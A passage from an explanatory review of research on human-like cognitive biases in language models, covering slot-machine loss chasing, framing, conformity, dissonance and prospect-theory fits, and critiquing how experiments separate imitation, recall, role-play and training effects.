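| LLaMA names one bet for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| LLaMA chooses a bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| LLaMA chooses a bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting LLaMA choose its bet amount once hardly changed the bankruptcy rate, and raising the maximum to $100 did not increase it. The rate jumped when LLaMA could choose the amount again every round. It then always bet again after its first loss and played about 16 rounds. Lee and colleagues conclude that the bankruptcies come from betting again after a loss, not from large stakes.

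This control is the most informative, and it rules out the explanation that one reckless bet bankrupts LLaMA. It is less clear why LLaMA kept playing. In the main experiment, LLaMA bet again after its first loss almost as often with fixed $10 bets (94.4%) as when it could choose the amount (94.8%), so it did not need to be able to change its bet to continue. But if a player with a fixed bet loses $70 of $100, the program would stake the remaining $30 on the next round, while a player who can drop to $20 can stay in for many more rounds. The ability to lower its bets may therefore have kept LLaMA playing.

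The conditions also differ in what LLaMA has to write. When it can change its bet, it has to name an amount for each round it plays. Otherwise, it only has to decide whether to continue. Asking for an amount may itself encourage LLaMA to name one instead of stopping. That bias would come from the task format, with no human source. An experimenter could test for it by asking LLaMA to confirm the old amount each round without letting it choose a new one.

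Either possibility is compatible with loss chasing. Loss chasing requires betting again after a loss, but a player that never quit once it could choose each bet would also bet again after every first loss. To show loss chasing, LLaMA would also have to behave differently after a loss than after a win, or when it was below its starting sum rather than above it.

### Did the models know the odds?

A model cannot work out that a game loses money unless it knows the win rate and the payout. The two versions of the paper print different prompts. In the first version, the basic prompt gave both numbers in every game, and the two odds modules only repeated them. The November version describes those modules as the source of the numbers. The bankruptcy rates for the four commercial models are the same in both versions, so the two sets of prompts are very unlikely to both be complete records of what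 those models received. If the later description is right, only the quarter of games with both odds modules gave the model both numbers, and missing information could explain some of the betting in the other games.

In the first version of the paper, LLaMA went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 slot-machine games, or 3.3%. In the November version, it went bankrupt in about 36% of 3,200 games, counting fixed and free betting together. A different prompt, different settings or a different way of reading the replies might explain the increase. Whatever the cause, an elevenfold change for the same model on nominally the same machine is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of LLaMA.

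Among prompts with the same number of modules, Lee and colleagues found that bankruptcy rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt stated the odds. Without matching for the number of modules, bankruptcy rates were 2.8 to 15.7 points higher with both odds modules present, in all four models they checked. LLaMA, for instance, went bankrupt in 79.0% of free-betting games with both odds modules and in 70.1% of the others. The rates were higher because prompts with both odds modules tend to have more modules overall, and bankruptcy rose with the number of modules, from 11.5% with none to 59.0% with all five.

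That comparison creates a new imbalance. The only two-module prompt that states both odds has no room for a goal, an instruction to maximise rewards or a hint about patterns, while each of the other nine has at least one of these. The lower bankruptcy rate could therefore come from the stated odds or from the absence of encouragement to play. The comparison still shows that stating the odds isn't enough to prevent bankruptcy, since prompts that stated both led to bankruptcy in at least 20% of games at every module count.

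### Goals and the investment task

The goal module had some of the largest effects. In one set of Gemma decisions taken from earlier games, adding the goal raised the average bet from about 5% of the balance to about 22% and cut the share of decisions to quit from 64% to 6%. The effect also appeared in an investment task that Lee and colleagues built, in which the model chooses among four options each round instead of betting on one machine. The goal prompt raised risk-taking in that task from about 19% to about 36% on the study's measure.

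The effect is less obviously a bias, because the goal module in the first version was an instruction to double the $100 to $200. On this machine, a player who keeps making $10 bets until reaching $200 or going broke succeeds roughly 25% of the time. A player who always bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything when the balance is too small for that, succeeds about 45% of the time. Big bets are therefore the better way to follow the instruction, even with a 55% chance of bankruptcy.

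A better sign of a problem is that the models often changed their goals. On a strict count of stated targets, the commercial models revised them at a rate of 36.8% with the goal prompt and 0.1% with the basic one. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model without a target has nothing to revise. But some of the revisions are hard to justify as obedience to the prompt. A model that raises its target after reaching it has no point at which to stop. In the investment task, for example, GPT-4o-mini had $200 and wrote that it would aim for "at least $500" to provide a buffer for future rounds.

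### Telling the model to stop

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added a "rationality instruction" stating that the game's expected value is negative and that stopping at once maximises it. Five models played 100 games in each condition, with either a fixed $70 bet or bets of their choice up to $70. With the instruction, the average gap between free and fixed betting fell from 22.0 points to 8.2.

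The average combines three different results. Gemini's bankruptcy rate under free betting fell from 32% to 2%, and Gemma's from 15% to 0%. LLaMA's fell from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction, so we can't tell from it how they would respond to the instruction. But GPT-4o-mini had gone bankrupt in 40% of its free-betting games with all five modules in the prompt and the same $70 maximum. "Bias" may not be the right word for its behavior, since a bias should persist when the prompt changes.

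The instruction gives the model both the answer and the reason for it, so a model that stops may be responding to the arithmetic or just following the instruction. LLaMA's 47% is more interesting because it kept betting until it went bankrupt in nearly half its games despite being told to quit, which is hard to explain by a lack of information about the odds. The cause could be a strong learned habit, or it could be that an eight-billion-parameter model is poor at following an instruction when the rest of the prompt is about placing bets.

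### The worked-example test

The November version includes one experiment that directly tests for imitation. Before the model played, Lee and colleagues put an example game in the prompt, with either a cautious player or one whose bets escalated. The reasoning is that if models copy the gambling they read about, they should go bankrupt more often after reading the escalating example.

Under both fixed and free betting, three commercial models each played 100 games after a cautious example and 100 after an escalating one. Only one of these six comparisons showed a clear difference. With free betting, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. The type of example made little difference to LLaMA, which went bankrupt in 81.5% and 82.0% of games under free betting, and Gemma's bankruptcy rate stayed at or near zero. The researchers infer that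 imitation explains little of the behaviour.

Several of these comparisons could not have shown an effect of the cautious example, because a bankruptcy rate of zero cannot fall. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had no bankruptcies with fixed bets and at most 8% with free bets, and rates this low make it hard to detect what influences bankruptcy. Lee and colleagues call the pairs at zero a floor, not evidence of no effect.

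Both examples also mistakenly showed a balance after a win that was too high by the amount of the stake. The escalating player won on a $40 bet and the cautious player on a $20 bet, so the mistake made escalation look more profitable than it was. Gemini may have been responding partly to this false profit, so the test's only positive result is uncertain too.

The design also compares the two examples only with each other, not with a prompt that has no example. The rationality experiment supplies a rough baseline, because it used the same $70 maximum and half of its games had no added instruction. In that baseline, LLaMA went bankrupt in 6% of games with fixed bets, compared with about 20% when the prompt included either the cautious or the escalating example. Gemma's bankruptcy rate fell from 15% under free betting to almost zero with either example. These are separate runs and the prompts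 may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that an example can change a model's play considerably even when the cautious and escalating versions have the same effect. Both examples show somebody playing, and LLaMA may have copied that.

The larger problem is that copying an example from the prompt and imitating human writing from pretraining are different processes. An example adds a few lines to the prompt for one game, and its influence has to compete with whatever the model learned from gamblers' stories in pretraining, which is already in its weights.

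LLaMA's bankruptcy rate stayed at 82% whichever example player it read about in the prompt, even a cautious one. This could happen if LLaMA had learned to chase losses from thousands of human accounts, because one example might not change so strong a habit. It could also happen if the habit came from a quirk of post-training rather than from human writing. Gemini's result is equally ambiguous, because a model that is easily swayed by an example could have acquired its ordinary way of betting from any source. The test measures how suggestible the models are, but finding out whether they learned to gamble from people requires changing their training data.

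### Gambling language in the replies

The models explained many of their bets, and the explanations often sound like a gambler's. Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that three losses suggested "a potential cold streak". Lee and colleagues searched the replies for such language with two lists of expressions. One includes phrases such as "overdue", "bound to win" and "new target". The other has thirty expressions, which they based on published definitions of gamblers' mistaken beliefs and finalized before using them.

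The models used more gambling language, as measured with either list, when the prompt set a goal. The increase ranged from 18 points in LLaMA to 78 in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini with the first list, and from 4 points in LLaMA to 45 in GPT-4.1-mini with the second. Some of the matching words could have come from the goal prompt, so the researchers removed four expressions and counted again. All six models still showed an increase.

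A keyword search cannot distinguish text that supports an idea from text that rejects it. After three losses, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet" to recover them faster, then added that this could use up its funds. The paper gives the sentence as an example of loss-recovery language, and "recover" is on its first list, even though the passage is a case against chasing losses. Similarly, "my strategy" counts towards the illusion of control, even if the strategy is to stop. Lee and colleagues note that the published questionnaires supply no word list for free text, so they chose the expressions themselves.

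Differences in game length also make the match counts hard to compare. The researchers counted matches on the first list by game, and goal prompts keep models playing longer. A model that writes twenty replies has more chances to use the word "overdue" than one that writes two.

The models' language also predicts their betting poorly. GPT-4.1-mini showed the largest increase on the second list but went bankrupt in only 6.3% of free-betting games, while LLaMA showed the smallest increase and went bankrupt in 72.3%.

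### Evidence from newer models

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and the LLaMA and Gemma models have eight and nine billion parameters, respectively. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on current models, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

In the most relevant experiment, from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine chat models a choice between a sure amount and a single 50:50 gamble. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble in 53.6% of trials where it had the lower expected value and 56.6% of trials where the two options were equal, so the difference seems to have had little effect on its choices. Five newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) took the gamble in 0.2% to 10% of trials where it had the lower expected value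 and in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher.

The newer models' good results on single gambles may not carry over to the slot machine. Those gambles had no goal and no shrinking balance to restore, and in the slot-machine study models did worst when they had a goal and could keep playing. Still, it would be surprising if models that choose this well lost all their money as easily as GPT-4o-mini. Marks and Vollberg also found that the models were much less loss-averse than people are usually said to be, with loss-aversion estimates (λ) from 0.88 to 1.59.

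*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a series of gambles and finds that the later models took more risks. A player who maximised expected value would have gambled on 55% of those trials, so taking more risks could be an improvement or a new error, depending on how often the earlier models gambled.

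Long betting tasks are closer to the slot machine in that the agent has to manage its money from bet to bet. *KellyBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this over a long run of football bets. It is named after the Kelly rule, a formula for the share of your money to stake on a favourable bet. If *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit per dollar staked, the share is *p* − (1 − *p*) ÷ *b*. For the Gwangju machine this gives 0.3 − 0.7 ÷ 2 = −0.05, and under the rule a negative result means not betting.

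Nearly all the agents discussed the rule, but many then used a cruder method. GPT-5.4 reasoned about the rule at length before adopting a simpler schedule of stakes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the rule but could not run it because it kept formatting its commands wrongly. In the end it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money, about £114,000 on the benchmark's scale, on a match between Burnley and Luton. The extreme-betting indicator would count that bet the same way as a desperate gambler's last bet, and a reader could not tell from the log of stakes alone that a software error caused it.

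In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had a larger model, GPT-4.1, play a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person, without telling it the odds. The rich character played an average of 1.1 rounds out of a possible 50, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. Dubedy connects this to prospect theory, saying the poor character gambles because it starts in a position of loss.

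The prompts offer a simpler explanation. The rich character started with $10,000 and instructions to "avoid unnecessary risk", while the poor one started with $50 and instructions to "take calculated risks". One of the three machines also broke even on average, and another favoured a patient player, so playing on wasn't always a mistake. The large difference between the characters shows how much a prompt can change the same model's behaviour. To learn whether the character itself was responsible, an experimenter would have to give all three characters the same money and instructions.

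## Ruling out recalled test items and role-play

A model that keeps betting after a loss may be applying a general rule it learned, repeating text from its training data, or writing as a gambler would. Researchers have mostly used classic psychology questions to test for recall and role-play.

### Changing a familiar problem

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* is 5 cents.

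A language model that says "5 cents" may have solved the equation or may remember the answer. Altered versions help to separate these possibilities:

| Version | Correct answer | Tempting shortcut | Recalled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| New numbers: a racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.60, and the racket costs $2.00 more | 30 cents | 60 cents | 5 cents |
| No trap: a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |

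Suppose a model gets the original right in 98% of runs and the racket version in only 60%. If most of its errors are "5 cents", it is reciting the answer to the original, and this recall can look like a bias. If most are "60 cents", it is taking the same shortcut people do, and its memory of the famous answer hid that bias on the original problem.

The version without a trap, in which the bat simply costs $1.00, detects a different kind of memory. A model that has memorized the method (subtract, then halve) can give the right answer for any new numbers, but it would still give "5 cents" here. For the same reason, invented problems are a stronger test than altered ones. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires a new question of this type to have an obvious wrong answer and a single right one, and to differ substantively from the published questions. Changing only the numbers does not meet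 the last requirement.

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of cognitive psychology tasks and found human-like behaviour on several of them. That same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that intuitive errors on bat-and-ball problems and similar trick questions appeared as models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in later chat models. Such a drop can come from better reasoning or from a memorized method, and researchers can distinguish the two only by testing models on problems without the usual trap.

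*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used such problems to test nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

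The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory interfered, at least when models answer without extended reasoning. But memory of individual riddles is only part of the explanation. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there, so they also seem to have learned a crude general rule that anything shaped like a riddle has one.

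### New versions of a framing problem

In a famous problem about risk, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. People tend to choose the certain option when its result is worded as 200 people saved, and the gamble when it is worded as 400 people dying, although both wordings describe the same outcome. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

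*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) added scenarios about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire to the disease problem, and worded each one in terms of gains and in terms of losses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When given only the scenario, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Memory of the disease problem can't account for all of this, because the four topics had equal weight and even a complete reversal on that problem would have added only 25 points to the average. However, the new scenarios keep the number 600 and a safe option that saves one third for certain, so a model might recognize the pattern.

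The size of the effect also depended on the other information in the prompt. With up to four cards of extra information about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which might explain why GPT-4.1's gap shrank even if its bias did not.

Newer models may not show the effect. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 20 models, in which wording swayed conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that framing had the opposite effect to the human one in all seven models it tested. It used only five questions for each bias, so the results may depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of models.

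### Naming the experiment

A model may also recognize an experiment and then behave as it expects a subject to behave, which combines recall with role-play. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this by varying the prompt's framing and the task's content separately. The prompt either named the psychological effect or presented the task as routine work, and the task was either the textbook version or one with the same structure and invented content.

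One of the tasks came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which about a third of people's answers about the length of a line followed a group that was obviously wrong. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, none of three models conformed in more than 1% of trials. When it did, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials on the textbook task and 39.2% on an invented task about matching symbols. Two Llama models still hardly conformed. In some replies, gpt-oss gave the correct length and then went along with the group. Bose notes that the name may have worked as an instruction to conform, since it includes the word "conformity".

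Inventing a task removes the model's knowledge of the subject along with its memory of the test, so a reasonable answer can look like a bias. Bose's results for anchoring, the pull of a previously mentioned number on an estimate, show this problem. The anchor had no effect on gpt-oss's estimates of real quantities, but the model's estimates for invented commodities followed it almost completely. The anchor was the only information available about those commodities, so using it was reasonable and isn't evidence that recall had prevented a bias from appearing with real quantities.

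### What a selective pattern implies

Yang Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tests of 18 human biases for a 2025 paper in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*. The models showed human-like biases in nearly half of the tests, according to *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. For example, they were overconfident and avoided options with unknown odds. But they did not commit the sunk-cost error, which is continuing with something because of what one has already put into it, or neglect base rates, as people do when a vivid description makes them overlook how common something is.

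The researchers asked the questions both in abstract form and as business problems about matters such as inventory and suppliers. Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* reports that the answers stayed mostly the same, and that the researchers concluded the biases did not come only from memorized examples. This is fair evidence against recall of particular sentences, but weaker evidence against recognition of a familiar problem in business terms, because management textbooks teach these biases with business examples.

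People make the sunk-cost error, but a model that avoids it could still be copying human writing, because economics textbooks tell readers to ignore sunk costs. Writers also warn against seeking only evidence that confirms one's beliefs, yet GPT-4 gave a biased answer every time on the test of that error. Unless someone predicts in advance whether a model will copy the error or the advice, the copying explanation fits any mix of biased and unbiased answers.

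Whether a question has an answer the model can calculate may be a better predictor of bias. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, from questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. The trend reversed for preferences, where Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six questions and the older Claude 2 to one. The absence of base-rate neglect fits this division, but the hot-hand fallacy doesn't, because it is a mistaken belief about probability and Chen's group found more of it in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

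The loss chasing in the gambling results is closely related to the sunk-cost error, since in both cases money already lost becomes a reason to continue. But Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss under any condition, and in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* the models were, on average, less willing to continue a failing course of action in situations where people would be more willing. If models had learned a general rule of pursuing losses, it should appear in these tests too. The slot machine may instead trigger something narrower, such as a gambling story or a habit of answering "bet" round after round. The comparison is only suggestive, because the sunk-cost tests used different models and asked single questions.

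If a model still showed a loss-chasing bias when tested with new wording, new numbers and an invented setting, it would be doing more than recalling test items, but it could still be following a rule learned entirely from human writing.

### Fitting prospect theory to models

Prospect theory lets researchers compare models with people in more detail because it predicts a whole pattern of choices. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) found in *LLM economicus?* that models' economic behaviour was neither entirely human-like nor entirely rational, and that most models struggled to behave consistently across settings.

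Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, first asked whether prospect theory describes the models' choices at all. They offered seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and fitted a standard version of the theory. In this version, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^σ and a loss of the same size has the value −λ*x*^σ, where λ measures loss aversion and σ measures how quickly the value of extra money diminishes. A third parameter, γ, describes how the chooser distorts probabilities. Fitting the theory means searching for the values of the three parameters that make the observed choices most likely.

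| Chooser | λ | Average error in predicted choice rates | Reliable fit by the study's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier study) | 2.63 | not given | not given |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 33 points | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 26 points | No |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 13 points | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 12 points | Yes |

The Gwangju group looked for the causes of gambling in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Taken literally, the model's λ of 0.01 means that it would accept a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $100. This suggests that prospect theory does not describe the model, at least on these lotteries. Explaining its betting as human-style loss chasing from a reference point therefore requires separate evidence.

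Even a good fit can depend on wording. Wang and colleagues found the percentage that each model treated as equal to a phrase such as "highly likely", then replaced the probabilities in the lotteries with the closest phrases. The models' loss aversion and probability weighting often changed substantially, though some of the change may come from imperfect matches between phrases and percentages. The fits for GPT-5-Mini and Gemini also come from unusual prompts, which forbade the models to calculate expected values.

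### Changing the character

To test for role-play, Bose added one sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and concerned with group harmony. In the named conformity experiment, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46.2% on the textbook task, but its conformity on the invented task reached only 3.8%. Llama therefore conformed often only when it had both a suitable character and a familiar test, as expected if it was playing a subject it had read about. With the same sentence, gpt-oss conformed in 96.7% of trials on the textbook task and 85.8% on the invented one, so recall of the textbook task explains little of its behaviour. However, describing a model as concerned with group harmony is close to telling it to agree.

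Bini and colleagues asked the models to play the opposite kind of character, a rational investor who maximises expected utility. The models' answers became only modestly more rational. If the biases had depended entirely on playing an unwise character, playing a rational one should have removed them. This result counts against a simple role-play explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a one-sentence instruction may be too weak to establish a new character.

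A second approach is to compare what a model chooses with what it predicts a person would choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) did this using 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles. After step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for the people's actual choices. When the prompt asked what "you" would choose, the correlation for GPT-4o's answers was 0.90. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) covers a later study with a similar conclusion.

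A model that expects people to be this rational is unlikely to become biased by imitating an ordinary person. It could still imitate a gambler, whom it may expect to be much less rational. Researchers could apply the test to the slot machine by asking the model what it, an average person and a regular gambler would each choose at the same point in the game. If the model's own bets matched only those it predicted for the gambler, that would strongly support the role-play explanation.

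Experimenters can also compare a chat assistant with its base model, the version that has only been pretrained and has no fixed character. If the base model shows a bias when continuing a news report, an exam paper and a diary entry, that bias can't depend on the assistant character. If the bias appears only in the assistant, the character may cause it, or post-training may have added it directly.

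### The dispute over cognitive dissonance

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable conflict between belief and action that people reduce by changing the belief. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tested GPT-4o for the same pattern in *Kernels of Selfhood* (*PNAS*, 2025).

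In the first experiment, Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. Compared with the control, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations and a hostile one lowered them by 1.8. The researchers acknowledged that a context window effect could explain these shifts without dissonance. The essay was still in the text from which GPT-4o predicted its next words, and praise earlier in a text makes more praise likely.

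The second experiment, with 900 runs, was meant to distinguish between the two explanations. Half the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The others said it could "freely choose", but added that one kind of essay would be more useful. Simple carry-over from the essay should be the same in both cases.

| Essay | Shift from control when ordered | Shift from control when "choosing" |
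|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The shifts are again in standard deviations, and choice increased both. The difference between ratings with and without choice was large for favourable essays (0.98) and small for hostile essays (0.25). To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had Claude 3.5 score all 600. Adjusting for quality did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o had a functional analogue of human selfhood, but left open whether it worked as people do. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), Lehr argued against simple copying as the explanation, saying that dissonance, unlike group biases, "isn't known to be embedded in language".

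Cummins and colleagues replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that GPT-4o's ratings followed the tone of an essay no matter who had written it. They also pointed out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects without anything like a sense of self. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also presented new data that they said invalidated the critics' evidence.

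The critics' explanation, that an essay's tone shifts the ratings regardless of who wrote it, accounts well for most of the effect. On the study's standardized scale, the gap between ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was ordered to write a particular essay and 2.32 when it could choose, so about three quarters of the gap appeared without any choice. People ordered to write an essay usually change their views little, so this part of the pattern doesn't resemble human behaviour. But tone alone doesn't explain the remaining quarter, which appeared only when GPT-4o could choose.

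Role-play could explain that quarter without assuming that GPT-4o has a self or experiences dissonance. Readers know that a voluntary essay is better evidence of its writer's opinion than one written under orders. A model trained on human text could learn this too, and would then continue a volunteer's text with more of the volunteer's opinion. Recall is also possible, because the researchers took the "freely choose" wording from standard dissonance experiments. To test for role-play, an experimenter could show GPT-4o essays that other people had written freely or under orders and ask it to predict how each writer would rate Putin. If choice changed these predictions as much as it changed GPT-4o's own ratings, we would not need to assume that GPT-4o was protecting a belief of its own.

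### Condemning a judgement the model also makes

Comparing a model's own judgement with its view of someone else's can also reveal a human-like inconsistency. *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2019) found that people use the proportions of men and women in a profession when they estimate probabilities, but criticize others for doing so. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

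Each model first estimated how likely a man or a woman working for an airline was to be the pilot, before and after learning that the person had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, a prompt described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a "Person X" who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. People's median ratings of this statement's fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence were between 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1.

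Vitali and Banaji consider the objection that the models may have inferred that Person X was prejudiced, or matched the statement to a familiar taboo. They answer that the same model had just made an equivalent judgement in the same session. The models' own probability estimates weaken this answer. In an earlier experiment with doctors and nurses, both models almost always gave a nurse exactly zero chance of performing surgery. If only doctors perform surgery, Bayes' rule makes a man and a woman who have both performed it equally certain to be doctors. By that standard Person X was wrong, and rating the statement low for accuracy was consistent rather than hypocritical. The lowest possible ratings for fairness are harder to justify this way.

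The models also didn't reproduce the human pattern closely. People objected strongly to the statement about doctors but much less to similar ones about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, while the models condemned them all. This uniform disapproval looks more like a blanket rule against generalizing about gender than a copy of people's graded reactions. In a game about sharing money, Claude gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who called the man and woman equally likely, while GPT-4o gave both about the same. Vitali and Banaji had predicted that Claude would be harsher because Anthropic trains it on written principles, but the experiment compared two finished assistants that differ in many other ways. Asking a base model the same questions would show whether the disapproval was there before assistant training.

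## Tracing a bias to the stage of training that produced it

The most direct way to find out where a bias came from is to change the training and see whether the bias changes. Suppose two models are trained identically, except that stories about gambling are left out of one model's training data. If only the model trained on those stories chases losses, the stories are the likely cause. When experimenters change only the prompt, as in the worked-example test, they still have to guess what the model was trained on.

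Few teams can run this experiment. Pretraining a capable model takes an enormous amount of computing, and the companies behind the best-known chat models keep their training data secret. The experiment also needs more than one run of each kind, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) considered pretraining one model on several bodies of text but rejected the idea as "costly and unrealistic". They repeated only the second stage of training, which takes less computing.

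### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky started with two pretrained models whose training data is public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. For post-training, OLMo's developers had used instruction data (example answers) from Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each model separately on each dataset, three times with different random seeds, which made 12 models. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so comparing models that differ only in seed shows how much of a bias is due to chance.

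They tested the models for 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark with 1,000 business problems per bias. Each problem has a neutral version and a version with something added that should make no difference to the answer. In a test of anchoring, for example, the neutral version asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate, and the other version first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction expected of people. For most of the biases, the researchers treat scores within 0.088 of zero as no bias.

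Bias scores varied considerably with the random seed used in training. One OLMo model trained on Tulu-2 scored 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, while two others that differed from it only in their seed scored −0.53 and −0.44. Anyone who compares a single pretrained model with a single assistant could mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of the training data.

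To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector, a list of coordinates that places the model at a point in a 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers then grouped the points by pretrained model and again by instruction data, and measured which grouping was tighter. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If *a* is a point's average distance from the others in its own group and *b* is its average distance from the other group, its silhouette is

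(*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*).

The average over all points is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scores for single scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

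The last column covers six models trained by other groups, included as a check. Grouping by pretrained model did best every time, and the researchers conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. The ranking is consistent, but all the scores are close to zero. On the 32 bias scores, models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining.

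The averages for individual biases are more mixed than the conclusion suggests:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, depended on the pretrained model. Loss aversion seemed to depend on the instruction data, since both models showed it after training on Tulu-2 and neither did after Flan. This is uncertain, because the OLMo developers' own model was also trained on Tulu-2 and scored −0.02. Of the 32 biases, the closest to loss chasing is escalation of commitment, a form of the sunk-cost error, and it hardly appeared in any group. The overall result therefore provides little evidence about where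 loss chasing would come from.

"Planted in pretraining" is also a claim about a stage of training, and human text is only one part of that stage. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, and any of these differences could explain why their biases differ. If human writing gave every model the same bias, it would raise all their scores equally and leave the distances between them unchanged, so the clustering experiment could miss the influence that the imitation explanation predicts.

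The two models barely showed the biases before instruction training. On a test with invalid arguments, OLMo scored 0.00 after pretraining and 0.53 after instruction training. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a "latent bias" that later training brings out. They inferred this from the models' answers and did not look for the bias in the models' internal states.

### Training on arithmetic alone

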